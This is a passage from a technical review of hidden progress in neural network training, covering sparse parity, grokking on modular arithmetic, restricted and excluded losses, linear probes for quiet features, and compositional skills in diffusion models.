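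In the experiments, weight movement rose during the plateau, while loss and accuracy showed no visible change. The movement curve clearly differed from both the control run on noise and the largest of n random walks without drift. Barak and colleagues also plotted the individual weights. The loss began to fall only once the weights on the secret bits had become larger than all the others, so the plateau lasted as long as this took. The team did not try to describe the movement curve mathematically or use it to forecast the end of the plateau.

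### A network whose whole course can be calculated

The same paper analyzes a simplified network, called a disjoint-PolyNet, throughout training. This network divides the n inputs into k groups that each contain one secret bit, computes a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the k sums. The population gradient is exactly zero for every irrelevant weight. The weight on each secret bit grows at a rate equal to the product of the other secret bits' weights, as in the product model without its braking term.

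If k = 3 and all weights start at 1, the weight v on each secret bit follows dv/dt = v². This gives v = 1/(1 − t), which grows without limit as t approaches 1. The weights on the irrelevant bits stay at 1. A group's sum has the right sign only if v outweighs the combined effect of the irrelevant bits in the group, which is typically about the square root of their number.

With 10,000 bits per group, the error is still 49% when v reaches about 35. At that point, each of the three sums has the right sign 64% of the time, but their product has the right sign only 51% of the time. This happens at t = 0.97, so the error stays at or above 49% for the first 97% of the training time and falls to zero in the last 3%. Barak and colleagues prove that for three or more secret bits, the share of training time spent at or above 49% error approaches 100% as the inputs get longer.

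The inputs have to be very long, though. With 100 bits per group the share is about 71%, and with 17 per group, close to the 50-bit task in the paper's experiments, it is only about 30%. The theorem also concerns the error rate rather than the loss. The loss in this calculation is minus the average product of the output and the label, which has no lower limit and falls from the start. The theorem also assumes that the initial weights on the secret bits have a positive product, which holds for half of all random initialisations.

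A companion theorem covers ordinary training with noisy batches, even batches of one example. With a suitable learning-rate schedule, a disjoint-PolyNet learns the task within about (n/k)^(2k−1) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof splits each weight's movement into a steady drift and accumulated noise that stays within fixed bounds, so the random-walk description applies literally to this network.

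### Layers that can only learn together

In the single ReLU unit, the signal is present in the first layer's gradient. Barak and colleagues also constructed a case where it is absent, using networks whose units square their weighted sums. One such layer can multiply at most two bits, so a parity of four bits takes two layers. The first computes products of pairs, and the second multiplies those products.

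If the first layer is trained alone, its population gradient for a parity of more than two bits is exactly zero, because everything the layer can compute involves at most two bits at a time. When all layers train together, the first layer's gradient also depends on the later layers, which supply the missing factors. In the experiments, networks with two squaring layers learned parities of up to four bits within 20,000 steps in all ten runs per setting. Networks with three squaring layers learned six bits within 50,000 steps, and seven bits (eight in one case) within 500,000. As expected, the networks failed whenever the parity had more bits than their layers could represent.

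Training the first layer separately is a poor way to measure whether it is learning anything useful, because this test would show no signal even though the same layer learns normally within the full network.

Progress on parity isn't always hidden. When Barak and colleagues replaced ReLU with the activation function z^k in wide two-layer networks, the plateau disappeared. With 1,000 hidden units and large batches, the error fell at a steady rate from the first steps. ReLU networks of the same width still had plateaus at every batch size. The paper doesn't explain why. Because the task, the data and the kind of training were the same, the task alone doesn't determine whether there is a plateau.

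### What the proofs cover

Barak and colleagues prove that gradient descent learns sparse parity in a standard two-layer ReLU network, but under conditions far from ordinary practice. The proof, which covers even numbers of secret bits, proceeds in three stages:

1. Every weight in the first layer starts at +1 or −1, and the units come in pairs whose outputs cancel, so the network's initial output is zero.
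2. The program takes one gradient step with a batch on the order of n^k examples. Weight decay erases the old weights during this step, so only the gradient remains. In a suitable unit, the weights on the secret bits are now close to 1/(2k) and the others are much smaller.
3. The program freezes the first layer and trains only the output weights. This is a convex problem, one without false minima, and gradient descent solves it reliably.

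The network needs about 2^k units, ignoring smaller factors, so that enough of them start with matching signs on the secret bits. Its width doesn't have to grow with n.

In the theorem, the secret bits emerge in a single step because the batch is large enough to reveal them at once. For 51 inputs and 4 secret bits, n^k is already about 6.8 million. The theorem therefore proves that the gradient contains the information needed to find the secret bits, but not that small batches accumulate this information gradually, as they do in the experiments.

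It is also not fully understood how the signal changes as the weights change. Barak and colleagues calculated exact gradients for small networks using every possible input. For ReLU units with uniform or Gaussian initial weights, the Fourier gap was often comparable to that of the majority function. In ten training runs of a single unit with a sine-shaped activation, the gap started out positive but somewhat smaller than majority's, then grew. They have no proof of this growth. They also suspect that moving weights can hurt learning, because the gradient changes before the network has gathered enough information from it. That might explain why training on larger tasks took longer than the original power law predicted.

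Later proofs close some of these gaps. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) reduced the total number of examples from about n^(k+1) to about n^(k−1), which matches the theoretical limit. Its method uses only the sign of each gradient entry and ignores entries below a threshold, which removes most of the noise on irrelevant weights. The method still starts from weights of +1 and −1 and needs about n^(k−1) examples per batch.

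For two secret bits, *SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) gives a much stronger result, proving that hidden progress occurs under nearly standard training. The theorem applies to a ReLU network with both layers training at once, a common loss function and batches only slightly larger than n. The proof splits each unit's weights into a useful part, which depends on the two secret bits, and the rest. In the first phase of training, the network's output is so small that the units hardly affect one another, and the useful part grows exponentially in many of them. The loss falls substantially only after this part dominates. The growth is exponential because there are only two secret bits, and the proof doesn't extend to three.

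*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses the same two-bit task with an extra bit that offers a shortcut. The network learns the shortcut first, and for a time its answers follow that bit. Weight movement would presumably rise early in such a run, but because of the shortcut rather than progress on the two-bit task.

It is less clear how much the results depend on the initial weights. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (2024) argues that starting from weights of +1 and −1 is a special case when the parity includes all n bits. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) proves that, with Gaussian initial weights, gradient descent with added noise needs exponentially many steps in the number of secret bits to make any real progress. The proof shows that the relevant Fourier coefficients, the same kind that produce the Fourier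 gap, are tiny. This is consistent with the experiments, which used at most a handful of secret bits, but it means that the mechanism weakens quickly as a skill involves more parts.

### Single bits in a half-trained network's answers

All the measures so far require access to the weights or gradients, but a network's answers might also reveal which bits it has found. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested this by training a small "student" network on the answers a large "teacher" gave at different stages of its own training.

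The task was to compute the parity of 6 secret bits among 100 inputs. The teacher had 50,000 hidden units, and its accuracy rose from chance to near perfection between about 9.7 and 10.8 million steps. During this rise, its outputs correlated much more strongly with each of the six secret bits than with the other inputs. The correct parity doesn't correlate with any single bit, so these correlations came from the teacher's errors and faded as it improved. They therefore reveal the positions of the secret bits partway through training but not at the end.

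The student had only 100 hidden units. It trained on one intermediate checkpoint of the teacher for a million steps and then on the finished teacher. It reached 100% accuracy when the intermediate checkpoint came from step 10.2 million, in the middle of the rise, but not when it came from the beginning or end of the rise.

Panigrahi and colleagues also prove that intermediate checkpoints help in a simplified setting. With a suitable intermediate checkpoint, the number of examples the student needs grows as 2^k·n², while a student that learns only from a nearly perfect teacher needs at least about n^(k−1). For this task, these expressions equal 640,000 and 10 billion, ignoring constants and the dependence on the target accuracy. The proof assumes large batches, whereas the experiments used one example at a time.

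Intermediate checkpoints do contain usable information about single bits, but the evidence comes from the transition, not the plateau. The checkpoint at 9.7 million steps came near the end of the plateau, yet its answers did not help the student. This fits the weight plots of Barak and colleagues, in which the secret bits' weights grow throughout the plateau but affect the loss only after they overtake the rest. Someone who monitored only the answers for single-bit correlations would probably notice them at about the time accuracy began to rise.

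Panigrahi and colleagues found a similar pattern in language tasks. They trained BERT models, transformers that fill in missing words, on sentences from an artificial grammar. The loss barely changed for the first 5% of training, dropped quickly over about the next 20%, and then declined slowly. They measured progress by hiding the words around a missing word and recording how much the model's prediction changed. This dependence on nearby words increased until the middle of the drop, then declined as the model began to use longer contexts. The checkpoint at the peak was also the most useful for teaching a student model. A larger model trained on Wikipedia and books went through the same three phases, and its dependence on nearby words also peaked in the middle of the drop.

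## What do restricted and excluded losses show before a network suddenly generalises?

In the modular addition run, unlike in sparse parity on fresh data, the network develops a general rule alongside memorised answers, which keep the rule from showing in either the training loss or the test loss. Restricted and excluded loss separate the rule from the memorised answers by deleting parts of the network's output and measuring the loss again.

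### The rule on a small scale

Nanda and colleagues used a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 hidden units. Its input is "a b =" and its output is a score for each of the 113 possible answers. Every gradient step used the whole training set of about 3,830 pairs, so each step was one epoch (a full pass through the data). They trained for 40,000 epochs with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, and repeated the run from five random initialisations.

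Addition modulo 7 shows the network's angle method with actual numbers. At the lowest frequency, w = 2π/7, each number stands for that many sevenths of a full turn. To add 3 and 6:

1. The network looks up (cos, sin) for each input, which is (−0.90, 0.43) for 3 and (0.62, −0.78) for 6.
2. It multiplies and combines them. The cosine of the summed angle is (−0.90)(0.62) − (0.43)(−0.78) = −0.22, and the sine is (0.43)(0.62) + (−0.90)(−0.78) = 0.97.
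3. It compares this angle with the angle of every candidate answer c. The score is 1 if they match and lower if they don't.

The correct answer is 2, because 9 leaves a remainder of 2. The table gives the scores for this frequency, twice this frequency, and both together.

| Candidate answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
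| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer scores 0.38 higher than the highest-scoring wrong answer with one frequency, and 1.60 higher with two. Modulo 113, the wrong answer that scores 0.998 at frequency 14 scores −0.990 at frequency 35.

In the real network, two attention heads do part of the multiplication in step 2. Their attention to an input and the information they copy both follow a wave at one frequency, so their output contains the product of the two. Most of the hidden units (433 of 512) also respond mainly to a single frequency. As a check, Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with a weighted sum of five such waves, and the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

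### How to compute the measures

Anyone with the saved checkpoints can compute both losses:

1. Take the finished network and find its key frequencies, the ones that its output weights actually use. In the main run these were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, out of 56 possible ones.
2. Load an earlier checkpoint and compute its scores for all 12,769 pairs. For each candidate answer, the scores fill a table with 113 rows (one for each a) and 113 columns (one for each b).
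3. Rewrite each table as a sum of waves along the rows and columns, using a two-dimensional Fourier transform.
4. For the restricted loss, keep the constant and the 20 terms that make up cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)) at the key frequencies, and set everything else to zero. For the excluded loss, delete the key frequencies and keep everything else.
5. Turn the waves back into scores and compute the loss. For the excluded loss, use only the training pairs.

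The method assumes that memorised answers have no particular pattern across the table, so they spread over thousands of waves. If they spread evenly, deleting 20 waves would remove less than 0.2% of what was memorised. The general rule lies entirely in those 20. A low excluded loss therefore means the network gets its training answers right without the rule, and a rising one means it has come to depend on the rule. Deleting the waves, unlike probing for them, tests whether the network uses them.

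Nanda and colleagues tracked two further quantities. The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly the weights' strength is spread across the frequencies. It is 0 if all 56 frequencies are equally strong and 0.91 if five are equally strong and the rest are zero. The weight norm, here the sum of the squared weights, measures the weights' total size and can be computed without knowing the task.

### Three phases

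In the main run, the measures divide training into three phases.

| | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training loss | Falls | Flat | Stays low |
| Test loss | High | Flat and high | Drops suddenly |
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | High | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
| Gini coefficient | Almost flat | Rises slowly | Rises sharply |

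The sum of squared weights falls gently during circuit formation and steeply during cleanup.

The excluded loss is the most useful of these measures during the plateau. It starts to rise about 8,000 epochs before the test loss drops, while the training and test losses both look flat. The restricted loss also moves early, but its curve bends when the test loss begins to drop, so it doesn't track progress perfectly smoothly. It also keeps falling during cleanup. Nanda and colleagues describe the circuit as formed well before the network generalises, but their curves better fit a circuit that is present by then and still getting stronger.

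The other four runs went through the same phases at different times. All five finished memorising by around epoch 1,400 but then took different amounts of time to generalise, so the speed of memorisation doesn't predict the length of the plateau.

### Why the test loss falls so late

During circuit formation, the network's scores are the sum of contributions from a general rule and from memorised answers. Both raise the right answer's score on training pairs, but the memorised part adds something close to noise on unseen pairs.

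Suppose the rule puts the right answer 5 points ahead of all the others, and the memorised part adds random noise with a standard deviation of 4 to every score. There are 112 wrong answers, and the largest gain among them is typically about 10 points, so a wrong answer usually scores highest. If the standard deviation falls to 1, the largest gain is about 2.5 points and the right answer nearly always scores highest, even though the rule hasn't changed. The restricted loss falls early because its calculation removes the noise, while the test loss falls only once training removes it.

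Weight decay keeps changing the network even when the training loss is almost zero, because it doesn't depend on the loss. With these settings it multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, which would halve a weight in about 700 steps if nothing opposed it. Minimising the training loss opposes this shrinkage, because the cross-entropy never quite reaches zero and larger scores always lower it a little further. The two effects settle into a balance, which Nanda and colleagues argue favours whichever solution reaches a given training loss with smaller weights. Storing answers takes more weight for each added example, while the rule takes the same weight for any number of examples.

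Their other runs fit this explanation quite well:

- With 10% or 20% of the pairs, the network never generalised within 40,000 epochs. With 60% or more, it generalised immediately.
- Modulo 53, where 30% of the pairs is only about 840 examples, it never generalised at a weight decay of 1 but did at 5.
- Modulo 401, where 30% is about 48,000 examples, it generalised immediately at every weight decay they tried.
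- Without weight decay it didn't generalise, and the excluded loss never rose.

Dropout, which switches off random hidden units during training, also led to grokking, as weight decay did, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights never did. The dropout networks show that a network can learn the task and still have a low Gini coefficient. Some of them got more than 99.95% of the unseen sums right, yet the Gini coefficient of their input weights was only 0.20 to 0.26, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 in one-layer networks trained with weight decay on different shares of the data.

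*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) reports that the frequencies already roughly align during the memorisation phase, when the network overfits with a distorted version of the wave solution. Weight decay then prunes unneeded frequencies. The final cleanup is very slow because the loss gradient has almost vanished by then, and test accuracy rises slowly to 100%. If this is right, memorised answers and the general rule are less separate, at least early on, than the restricted and excluded losses imply.

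### From sums to permutations

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tried the same measures on a family of related tasks. In their main example, the network is given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects and has to output the one that results from doing both, where the order matters. They trained a network without attention on 40% of the 14,400 possible pairs.

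According to their analysis, the network turns each rearrangement into a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix of each candidate answer. The comparison uses the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries), which is largest for the right answer. Modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)). The general version replaces key frequencies with key representations, which are different ways to assign matrices to rearrangements.

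The main run used two representations. The "sign" representation assigns each rearrangement +1 if it takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. The phases looked the same as before but took much longer. Memorisation lasted until epoch 2,000, circuit formation until 87,000 and cleanup until 120,000. The network learned the sign by about epoch 250 and the standard matrices by about 50,000, which was 37,000 epochs before the test loss dropped.

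These results suggest two limits on using such measures as a warning. First, each representation appeared in the weights suddenly, so even a measure that detects progress hidden from the test loss may not give a smooth curve to extrapolate. Second, the sign representation narrows the answer to half of the candidates but can't solve the task alone. When Chughtai and colleagues trained smaller networks, even those that never generalised learned the sign early. A measure that tracked only the sign would have given a false alarm in those networks.

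The restricted loss was also worse than Chughtai and colleagues' text suggests. They report that keeping only the expected terms doesn't harm performance, which is true for rearrangements of five objects. But for addition modulo 113, in the same type of transformer that Nanda and colleagues used, the average test loss was 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ and the average restricted loss was 0.021, about 80,000 times higher. In Nanda and colleagues' study, the finished network's restricted loss was lower than its full loss. One possible reason is that Chughtai and colleagues deleted terms from the hidden activations and not from the final scores. Their figures are also averages over four runs, so one bad run could account for most of the difference. Either way, the restricted loss evidently depends on where the terms are deleted.

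### Subtraction, where the restricted loss misleads

In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on several operations modulo 97. They found that addition does not carry over easily to subtraction, even though a − b is a plus the negative of b. They split the trained networks' scores into the key frequencies, the other frequencies, and a remainder that the expected waves don't capture, then computed the loss with different parts kept.

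| Parts of the scores kept | Loss for addition | Loss for subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Key frequencies only (restricted loss) | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.71 |
| Key and other frequencies | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.56 |
| Key frequencies and remainder | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Everything except key frequencies | 5.4 | 21.9 |

The network needs only the key frequencies for addition, but for subtraction, deleting the other frequencies makes the loss 40 times higher. Deleting the key frequencies is far more damaging. A restricted loss of 0.71 corresponds to a probability of roughly 49% for the right answer, while the full network gives that answer a probability of almost 100%. Someone who relied on the restricted loss would conclude that the network had only half learned the rule.

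The last row is more encouraging because both networks do worse than guessing (a loss of about 4.6) without the key frequencies. The excluded loss would therefore still have shown that the subtraction network depends on those frequencies. The restricted loss is more fragile because it only works if the researcher has found *every* part of the solution, whereas the excluded loss works if they have found an essential part.

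Multiplication poses a different problem because the network used all frequencies about equally, so there is no short list of key ones to keep or delete. The way the inputs are numbered may partly explain this. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and multiplying two of these numbers means adding their exponents. A few waves might be enough if the numbers were listed in that order, but a researcher would have to know to do this before computing the measure.

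### Doing without the finished network

The main objection to both losses is that step 1 of the procedure requires a network that has already learned the task. Studying a different run isn't enough, because the frequencies differ between runs. Nanda and colleagues found frequencies 40, 44 and 53 in another run with identical settings, so anyone tracking the main run's five frequencies in that run would have tracked the wrong ones.

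A footnote in the original paper offers a partial fix. At each checkpoint, one can compute the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the highest value, which rises if the network has come to depend on any of them. Nanda and colleagues say the resulting curves look broadly similar to those of the ordinary excluded loss, though they don't show them. Researchers could compute this version during training, but they would still need to know that the solution will consist of waves. This is now known for modular addition, but was a discovery in 2023.

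Restricted and excluded losses can also be defined using the correct answers instead of the network's internal mechanism. *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) does this for a task whose correct outputs form a checkerboard on a 48 × 48 grid of inputs. The restricted loss is computed from only the part of the output that follows the checkerboard, and the excluded loss from the rest. This needs no reverse engineering, but it works only when someone can write down the complete rule, and it doesn't show how the network computes its answers.

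Furuta and colleagues propose two measures that can be computed directly from the weights, without a list of frequencies. One is the share of wave components that are at least half as strong as the strongest, which drops when a few frequencies dominate. The other compares the sine and cosine parts at each frequency and drops when one kind dominates. The first drops for addition and subtraction, and the second drops for multiplication. Both change at about the same time as test accuracy, so they give little warning. With a cutoff lower than one half, the first measure starts to drop only after test accuracy has reached 100%. The measures do seem to avoid some false alarms, since they stayed flat in examples where the network never generalised.

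Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Progress Measures*, object to the whole approach. In their view, existing measures describe properties of the weights after weight decay has acted, but nobody has proved that training must produce these properties. A network may have sparse frequencies when it generalises without generalising because of them. They argue that the essential property is uniformity, meaning that weight decay evenly spaces the embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent its inputs. Their replacement measure is the average distance between each input's embedding and the next input's, for inputs from 0 to p − 1. In experiments with four primes, this average fell together with the test loss.

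The criticism is fair, but the replacement measure has the same weakness. Furuta and colleagues also trained networks whose embeddings stayed frozen at their random initial values, and these networks still generalised on addition, subtraction and multiplication. With frozen embeddings, the average distance can't change, so it doesn't have to fall for a network to generalise. Gu and colleagues say that uniformity may lie in other parts of the network, but their measure doesn't cover those parts.

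It's also unclear whether the average distance measures uniformity. If the five frequencies from the main addition run were equally strong, the codes of neighbouring numbers would be about 18% further apart than those of two randomly chosen numbers, even though the arrangement is perfectly regular. The measure isn't adjusted for the overall size of the codes, so it also falls if weight decay shrinks them all, and it might reflect little more than the weight norm. In deeper transformers, Gu and colleagues found that it kept falling while test accuracy swung up and down.

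Their experiments on the choice of training examples raise a further difficulty for any measure computed only from the weights. Training on a random 30% of the pairs modulo 97 was enough for perfect test accuracy. When they first set aside a square block of pairs for testing and drew the training examples from the rest, test accuracy peaked at 99% for the smallest block and 57% for the largest. With a wide strip set aside instead, it peaked at under 8%. How far a network generalises depends partly on which examples it has seen, so we can't predict it just from a sign that the network is about to generalise.

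*Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) makes the broadest claim to a general measure so far. It separates the learning of internal representations from the learning of the readout, the final step that turns them into answers. The paper reports that its metrics reveal hidden progress in sparse parity, modular addition and group composition without analysis of each task, but that they are harder to interpret than measures built from a known algorithm. The excluded loss shows which rule the network has started to use, whereas a general measure may show only that something useful is developing.

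## Are the parts of an algorithm learned before the whole works?

In transformers that learn arithmetic and graph problems, a linear probe can often read intermediate results, such as carries, while the loss is still flat. The probe shows which part of the skill is developing, unlike a general measure of hidden progress. There is much less evidence that the networks later build their final solution from these early parts.

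### What subtask losses and probes measure

A subtask loss measures how well the network does one part of the skill that appears in its output, such as one digit of a sum. A low loss means the network can do that part. The carries in an addition don't appear in the output, so researchers need a probe to measure them.

A successful probe is weaker evidence, because it has its own weights and is trained on the correct values. It may find information that the network ignores, or do part of the calculation itself. Probes can do well even on an untrained network. In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), probes for drug-likeness scored 0.586 on a trained network that designs molecules and 0.581 on an untrained copy. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so training had changed something that the probes did not detect.

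A wide untrained layer contains many different mixtures of the input that a probe can combine. In simulations for *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026), once the layer had about 100 hidden units, a probe recovered the target quantity as well from an untrained network as from a trained one. The reverse regression, which predicts the activations from the quantity, distinguished the two networks at every width.

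A probe can read some quantities directly from the input, without a network. For example, a number's remainder after division by 2 depends only on its last digit. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) found that probes read such remainders perfectly from both the raw digits and an untrained encoder. Probe results for the trained network stood out only on quantities that combine several digits. The paper therefore recommends two baselines for digit tasks, an untrained network and the input alone.

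Another control is to train the same probe on shuffled labels. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probed six language models for the colour of an object and counted a success if the right answer was among the probe's top ten. The probes succeeded 82 to 88% of the time, but those trained on shuffled labels succeeded 88 to 99% of the time. There are few common colours, so a list of ten probably covers most of them.

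A failed probe doesn't prove that information is absent. If the activations contain two bits as separate numbers, no linear probe can detect whether the bits differ, but a slightly more complex nonlinear probe can. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

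### Ten algorithmic tasks

*Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, by Naidu, Wang and colleagues, reports the most extensive search for hidden parts. They trained transformers on ten tasks: binary addition and multiplication, a two-stage majority vote, five graph problems, and two problems of choosing the best part of a list. They did 18,544 runs, all on fresh data, with different model sizes, batch sizes and learning rates, then took the best result for each compute budget.

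Six tasks had a slow phase followed by a fast one. For addition, the majority vote, and both list problems, the loss was roughly constant and then dropped to nearly zero. For multiplication and breadth-first search, one of the graph problems, the loss fell gradually during the slow phase and then more steeply.

Naidu and colleagues listed the intermediate values that a textbook algorithm would compute and trained probes to read them. They call a value that becomes readable during the slow phase a quiet feature, and one that becomes readable during or after the drop in loss a loud feature. Most of their plots compare separate networks of the same size trained with different compute budgets, but quiet features also appeared within single runs.

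### What the carry probe reads

In the addition task, the network receives two binary numbers, lowest bit first, and writes their sum in the same order. To add 6 and 3 with four bits, the input is 0110 + 1100 and the correct output is 10010. At each digit of the answer, one probe tests for the carry needed for the next digit, and another tests for the next bit of the first number.

| Digit just written | Carry | Next bit of first number | Next bit of second number | Next digit |
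|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The next digit is the parity of the three bits before it, meaning it is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. As in sparse parity, knowing two of the bits doesn't help predict the digit without the third, so a carry can become readable without lowering the loss.

The probes for both features began to work before the loss dropped, starting with the early digits. But a probe could beat chance on the carry by using only the digit just written, because the carry is the opposite of that digit in exactly 75% of random sums. The untrained baseline should control for this because the digit is part of the input at that position.

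It doesn't control for a second shortcut. Let x and y be the two input bits that the network has just added, and z the digit it wrote. The carry is 1 exactly when x + y − z is at least 1. A linear probe can calculate this sum itself, so it could recover every carry from a network that has only copied x and y to the right position. Copying the bits is progress, since addition requires it, but the probe's success doesn't prove that the network has computed the carry.

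### What happens when the features are removed

To test whether the networks use these features, Naidu and colleagues removed them from the activations. If x is the list of activations, w the probe's weights and b its constant, they replaced x with

x* = x − ((w·x + b)/‖w‖²) w.

This is the smallest change that makes the probe assign a probability of 50% to each answer. They made it at every position in the layer where the probe had worked best, and compared its effect with that of removing random directions.

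For 16-bit addition, removing the carry direction raised the loss from 7.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 3.1 × 10⁻², while removing a random direction left it nearly unchanged at 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰. In breadth-first search, removing the queue (the list of places to visit next) raised the loss from 8.7 × 10⁻⁴ to 0.13, while removing a random direction raised it to only 4.9 × 10⁻³. The table gives the corresponding changes in accuracy relative to removing a random direction.

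| Task and input size | Feature removed | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, 16 bits | Carry | −41.2 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Carry | −50.4 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Carry | −75.1 |
| Addition, 16 bits | Bit of first number | 0.0 |
| Addition, 32 bits | Bit of first number | −92.7 |
| Addition, 64 bits | Bit of first number | −6.4 |
| Multiplication, 16 bits | Carry | −20.3 |
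| Multiplication, 16 bits | Bit of first number | −0.05 |
| Maximum subarray, 64 numbers | Whether the previous number is negative | −4.1 |
| Breadth-first search, 11 points | Queue | −43.6 |

The carry results are good evidence that the networks use something along the carry direction. The paper also calls individual quiet features "causally necessary for task performance", which is too strong. After the removal, the 16-bit network still got 58.8% of its answers right. Accuracy must count whole answers here, because a loss of 0.031 per token is far too low for 41% of the digits to be wrong. If errors at different digits are independent, the network still got about 97% of the digits right. Without any access to the carries, its loss would be about 0.5 or higher, so it must have had another source for most of the carries, perhaps other directions or a later layer that recomputes them.

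A probe can decode information that a network doesn't use. In the 16-bit network, the probe could decode the bit of the first number, yet removing that bit changed nothing. Removing it destroyed almost all of the 32-bit network's accuracy but did little harm to the 64-bit network. These differences probably have more to do with the individual networks, or with the layers where the probes happened to work best, than with addition.

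### Are the early features part of the finished solution?

The removal experiments don't answer this, because most of these networks had already learned the task. Before the removal, the addition networks had a loss below 10⁻⁹ and the breadth-first search network was 99.7% accurate. Only the 16-bit multiplication network, at 76.8% accuracy, had not fully learned its task. The results show that a carry direction matters in a finished network, but not that the network built its solution from the carries that were readable during the plateau.

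Repeating the test during the plateau wouldn't help much, because when a network performs at chance, its performance can't fall much further. Suppressing the carry throughout the plateau and checking whether the loss drops later than usual would be more informative. One could also remove the direction found during the plateau from the finished network.

The solution may not stay the same. For many quiet features, the probe's loss rose again in networks trained with the largest budgets, although it remained better than the untrained baseline. Naidu and colleagues suggest that these networks may have learned alternative representations. The comparison is between separately trained networks, so it doesn't show that any one network discarded an early feature. Still, a fading probe signal isn't necessarily a sign of failure.

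Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, similarly finds that probes can extract the correct next token from a network before the network can produce it. He trained transformers of six sizes on eight algorithmic tasks at once and applied linear probes to the last layer at different checkpoints. The result is surprising because the network's own output step is also a linear readout of that layer, so it could have produced the right answer with better weights. However, each task had only 160 examples for training the probe and 40 for testing it, so small differences in probe accuracy mean little.

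### The order of learning

Networks also don't necessarily learn the parts in the order the algorithm needs them. Breadth-first search explores a set of connected points. It visits a starting point, adds that point's neighbours to a queue, then does the same for each point in the queue. The algorithm therefore needs a point's neighbours before it can add them to the queue. In the experiments, however, the queue was a quiet feature and the list of neighbours was a loud one. The probes could also read the queue near the end of the answer before they could read it near the beginning, the reverse of the order in addition.

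The explanation may be simple. Late in the search, the program has usually discovered every point, so the queue contains exactly the points not yet in the answer. A network can keep track of these without examining any connections. If it does this, the early queue feature partly records which points remain, and a probe named after a step in the algorithm can succeed before the network has learned that step.

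### Composite skills in image generation

In image generation, the parts of a composite skill are visible in the output. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, trained diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, on pictures of simple shapes. The training images showed large red circles and three variations that each changed one property: large red triangles, small red circles and large blue circles. The hardest test was to draw a small blue triangle, which changes all three properties.

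Three classifiers judged the shape, size and colour of each generated image, and accuracy was the product of the probabilities they gave to the correct values. This product rose suddenly during training, while the average of the three probabilities rose more smoothly. Some of the abruptness comes from the scoring, as with the five-step answers.

The rest came mostly from colour. By the fourth pass through the data, the images had roughly the right shapes and sizes, but the model kept drawing in red, the most common colour in the training set. It didn't produce a blue triangle of the right size until around the fortieth pass. When two factors are already close to 1, the product roughly equals the third, so learning colour late was enough to cause the jump.

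Okawa and colleagues explain the general pattern with a simple model. If a network has a probability p of learning each part at any step, and never forgets one, the probability that it has all n parts after t steps is

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

With p = 0.05, P reaches one half after 14 steps for one part, 31 for three and 53 for ten. The curve becomes sharper as n grows, but the wait increases only slowly because each part develops independently. In the product model of gradient descent, each extra part can make the plateau many times longer, because each part develops slowly while the others are weak. Independence is more plausible for images, where the training loss directly penalises a wrong colour, than for addition, where the loss does not directly penalise a wrong carry.

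Even for images, independence is only an approximation. The model learned to use blue in combinations closer to the training data around the twentieth pass, long before it drew small blue triangles, so "using blue" was not a single ability. The results carried over only partly to photographs of celebrities, where the model learned one unseen combination before some of those in its training set. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024), a later theoretical study, predicts that accuracy on unseen combinations can rise and fall during training, and confirms this in diffusion models. It is therefore not safe to extrapolate from an early rise in that accuracy.

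### Eliciting a skill before ordinary prompts can

An intervention that makes the network perform the skill is stronger evidence than a probe. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones. With ordinary prompts, some of the five runs succeeded almost every time after about 8,000 training steps, while others never did.

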